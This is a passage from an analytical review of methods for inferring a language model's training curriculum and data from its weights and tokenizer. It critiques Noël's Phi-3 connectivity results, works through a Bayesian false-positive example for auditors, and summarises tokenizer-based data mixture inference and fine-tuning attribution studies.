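The advantage over random heads is also hard to interpret. Noël reports that connectivity collapsed 2.2 times faster with the chosen heads. If this means the fall was 2.2 times as large, connectivity must have started at about 0.24, which matches neither the active nor the passive value. Starting from 0.90, connectivity would have fallen by 0.75 with the chosen heads and 0.70 with random ones.

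A more informative experiment would ablate the chosen heads and test whether Phi-3 can still identify who did what in a passive sentence, with other layer-2 heads as matched controls. Noël does report a link with performance. Across the ten languages, the change in Phi-3's connectivity correlated at −0.976 with how difficult the sentences were for the model. But the change was −0.62 for English and between −0.06 and 0 for the other nine languages, so the correlation depends almost entirely on English.

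To repair the drop, Noël took the average layer-2 state on active sentences, subtracted the average on passive ones, and added a fraction of the difference to the model's state as it processed passive sentences. He measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Improvement | Lost connectivity restored |
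|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.41 | 34.75 | 9.5% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 113.02 | 90.93 | 19.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3B | 130.98 | 95.93 | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The intervention improved Phi-3 the least, and the two models that Noël considers healthy improved two to three times as much. If poor connectivity made passives hard for Phi-3, restoring it should have helped Phi-3 the most. Noël explains the result by saying that the intervention repaired a fault in Phi-3 and strengthened working processes in the others. That is possible, but his explanation would fit almost any set of improvements. The intervention may simply move passive sentences towards active ones in every model. The last column is little help, because Mistral and Llama had lost almost no connectivity to restore.

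As a check, Noël added the same vector at layer 20, where perplexity improved by only 2.08%. He concludes that the fault is in layer 2. But a vector calculated from layer 2 may not represent the same thing in layer 20, so a fairer check would use one calculated from layer 20.

Neither the knockouts nor the repair is evidence about the curriculum. Even if both had worked perfectly, they would have shown only that Phi-3 has a weak spot in layer 2, which could have come instead from the architecture, the seed or the instruction tuning.

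### Sorting nine models into families

Noël's claim that one number sorts models by origin comes closest to forensic identification. The number is the smoothness of layer 2, which measures how closely the token vectors follow the attention graph. Both Phi-3 models scored below 0.5, the Qwen models between 0.5 and 1, and the Llama and Mistral models at 1 or above. All nine models fell into the right group, although the paper counts four Qwen models in this result and lists only three in its methods.

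Sorting all nine models correctly is weaker evidence than it appears, because models in the same family tend to resemble one another. Suppose a measurement is similar within each family but otherwise random, and we choose the two cutoffs after seeing the values. The nine models come from four families, and the sorting succeeds whenever Llama and Mistral end up next to each other. This happens in 12 of the 24 possible orders of the families, so the random measurement would sort all nine models correctly half the time.

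Noël did keep the cutoffs fixed for a further test, and all four additional checkpoints landed in the right group. These were base and instruction-tuned models, so the test shows that the score is fairly stable within a family. He also counts Google's Gemma-2-2B as a success because its score of 0.91 put it in the middle group, but the only other models in that group are from Qwen. If the groups represent families, Gemma is in the wrong one. If they represent curricula, we would need to know that Gemma and Qwen had similar training before counting this as a success.

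Noël acknowledges several of these limits. He writes that comparisons between families mix curriculum with architecture, and that the sorting result doesn't guarantee attribution in general. He also says his work doesn't explain why some curricula would create the weakness, and he calls for controlled training runs that systematically vary the curriculum while keeping the architecture identical. These caveats are sound, and they undercut the abstract's claim that the method is a practical tool for verifying how a model was trained.

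The controlled experiment would be simple to design. A researcher could fix the architecture and tokenizer, then train some models on code first and chat later and others on the same text shuffled together, using several seeds for each group. Comparing the share of models in each group that developed the drop would show how informative the drop is about training order.

### How much a sign should change an auditor's mind

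Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that a developer trained a certain model on code first and chat later. The model shows a sign that appears in 90% of models with that history (the hit rate). It also appears in some share $f$ of models without it (the false-positive rate). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the history is now

$$P(\text{history}\mid\text{sign})=\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7f}.$$

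Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have the history, and 270 of these show the sign. If the false-positive rate $f$ is 0.4, the sign also appears in 280 of the other 700 models, so finding it raises the probability that a model has the history from 0.3 to only 0.49. If $f=0.01$, the sign appears in only seven of the 700, and the probability rises to 0.97. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a high hit rate is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know the false-positive rate.

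Kundu's language test is an extreme case. Claude answered "English" in all five attempts on the English model and in all ten attempts on the other two. Its hit rate and false-positive rate were both 100%, so the answer provides no evidence about the training language.

To measure $f$ for a claim about curriculum, researchers have to test models they know weren't trained with that curriculum. In Noël's main comparison, none of the six models from outside the Phi family showed the drop. If those six models are independent, zero false positives is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level, close to the worse case above. Including Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-4 lowers the limit to 28%. The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the models are closely related and their full training records aren't public. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take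 about 300 independent models with no false positives.

Researchers can test whether a developer used a particular text without training new models. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that a model's low loss on a text is poor evidence by itself, because researchers don't know how often a model that had never seen the text would do equally well. An author can establish this false-positive rate in advance by picking one of 100 strings at random and hiding it in a web page. If a model never trained on the page, there is only a 1% chance that it assigns the hidden string the lowest loss of the 100. The paper makes the same case for watermarked data and for getting a model to reproduce its training data. None of these methods can reveal a curriculum, and a hidden string works only if the author planted it before the developer collected the data.

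### Methods with more to go on

Other attempts to recover training data have a firmer basis because they use something in addition to the finished weights. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most current language models use a type called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes and creates thousands of new tokens, each by merging the pair of neighbouring tokens that then occurs most often in its training text. Developers often publish the list of merges, even for models whose weights they keep secret.

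Every merge gives information about the text, because the chosen pair must have been the most frequent at that point. Suppose the text is a mixture of code and English, with a share $\alpha$ of code. In a sample of each, a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 900 times in the code and never in the English, while "t" followed by "h" occurs 100 times in the code and 500 times in the same amount of English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, then

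$$900\alpha\ge100\alpha+500(1-\alpha),$$

so at least 38% of the text was code. Other merges set upper limits, and thousands of them together leave little room. Hayase and colleagues write all these conditions as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Their samples don't match the original text exactly, so they allow small violations and look for the mixture that needs the fewest.

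The method was tested on tokenizers trained on known mixtures, with 100 tokenizers for each setting. For mixtures of five natural languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the best alternative method. For mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points, probably because these are harder to tell apart by their letter pairs. For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that the training text was 99% English for GPT-2's tokenizer and 63% code for GPT-3.5's. Llama 3's list of merges also revealed some of its tokenizer's history, since the first 100,000 merges were copied from GPT-3.5's.

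This inference works better than the spectral one because each merge follows from a count by a known rule, with no random seed or gradient involved, and because researchers can train many tokenizers with little compute to check the answers. But it requires sample text for every category, and omitting an important category could distort the other estimates. The estimates also describe the tokenizer's training data, which is only indirect evidence about the model's data because a developer can train the two on different mixtures.

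For fine-tuning, the extra information can be the model from before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies how a model's activations differ before and after it trains on a narrow subject. Comparing the two models removes much of what they share, including most of the effects of pretraining, so there is far less to infer than a whole training history. Traces of one narrow subject should also be easier to read than traces of a broad mixture.

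In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) also use the weights from before and after fine-tuning, along with a large collection of public documents. They use gradients to select the documents that best match the fine-tuning, then test the selection by training a model on it. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, accuracy was 65% after training on random documents and 80% after training on documents the method selected, compared with a benchmark of 88% for expert data. For a model fine-tuned on web documents from the MSMARCO collection, the method lowered perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the expert model.

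The method works even if the public collection contains none of the original training documents, which makes it useful to someone who wants to build a similar model. It is also a clear case of the identification problem. Documents that the developer never used can train a model nearly as well, so a good match doesn't prove that the developer used the selected documents. If the developer released the original data, researchers could test its influence directly by removing parts of it and retraining, as Chen and colleagues did in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.
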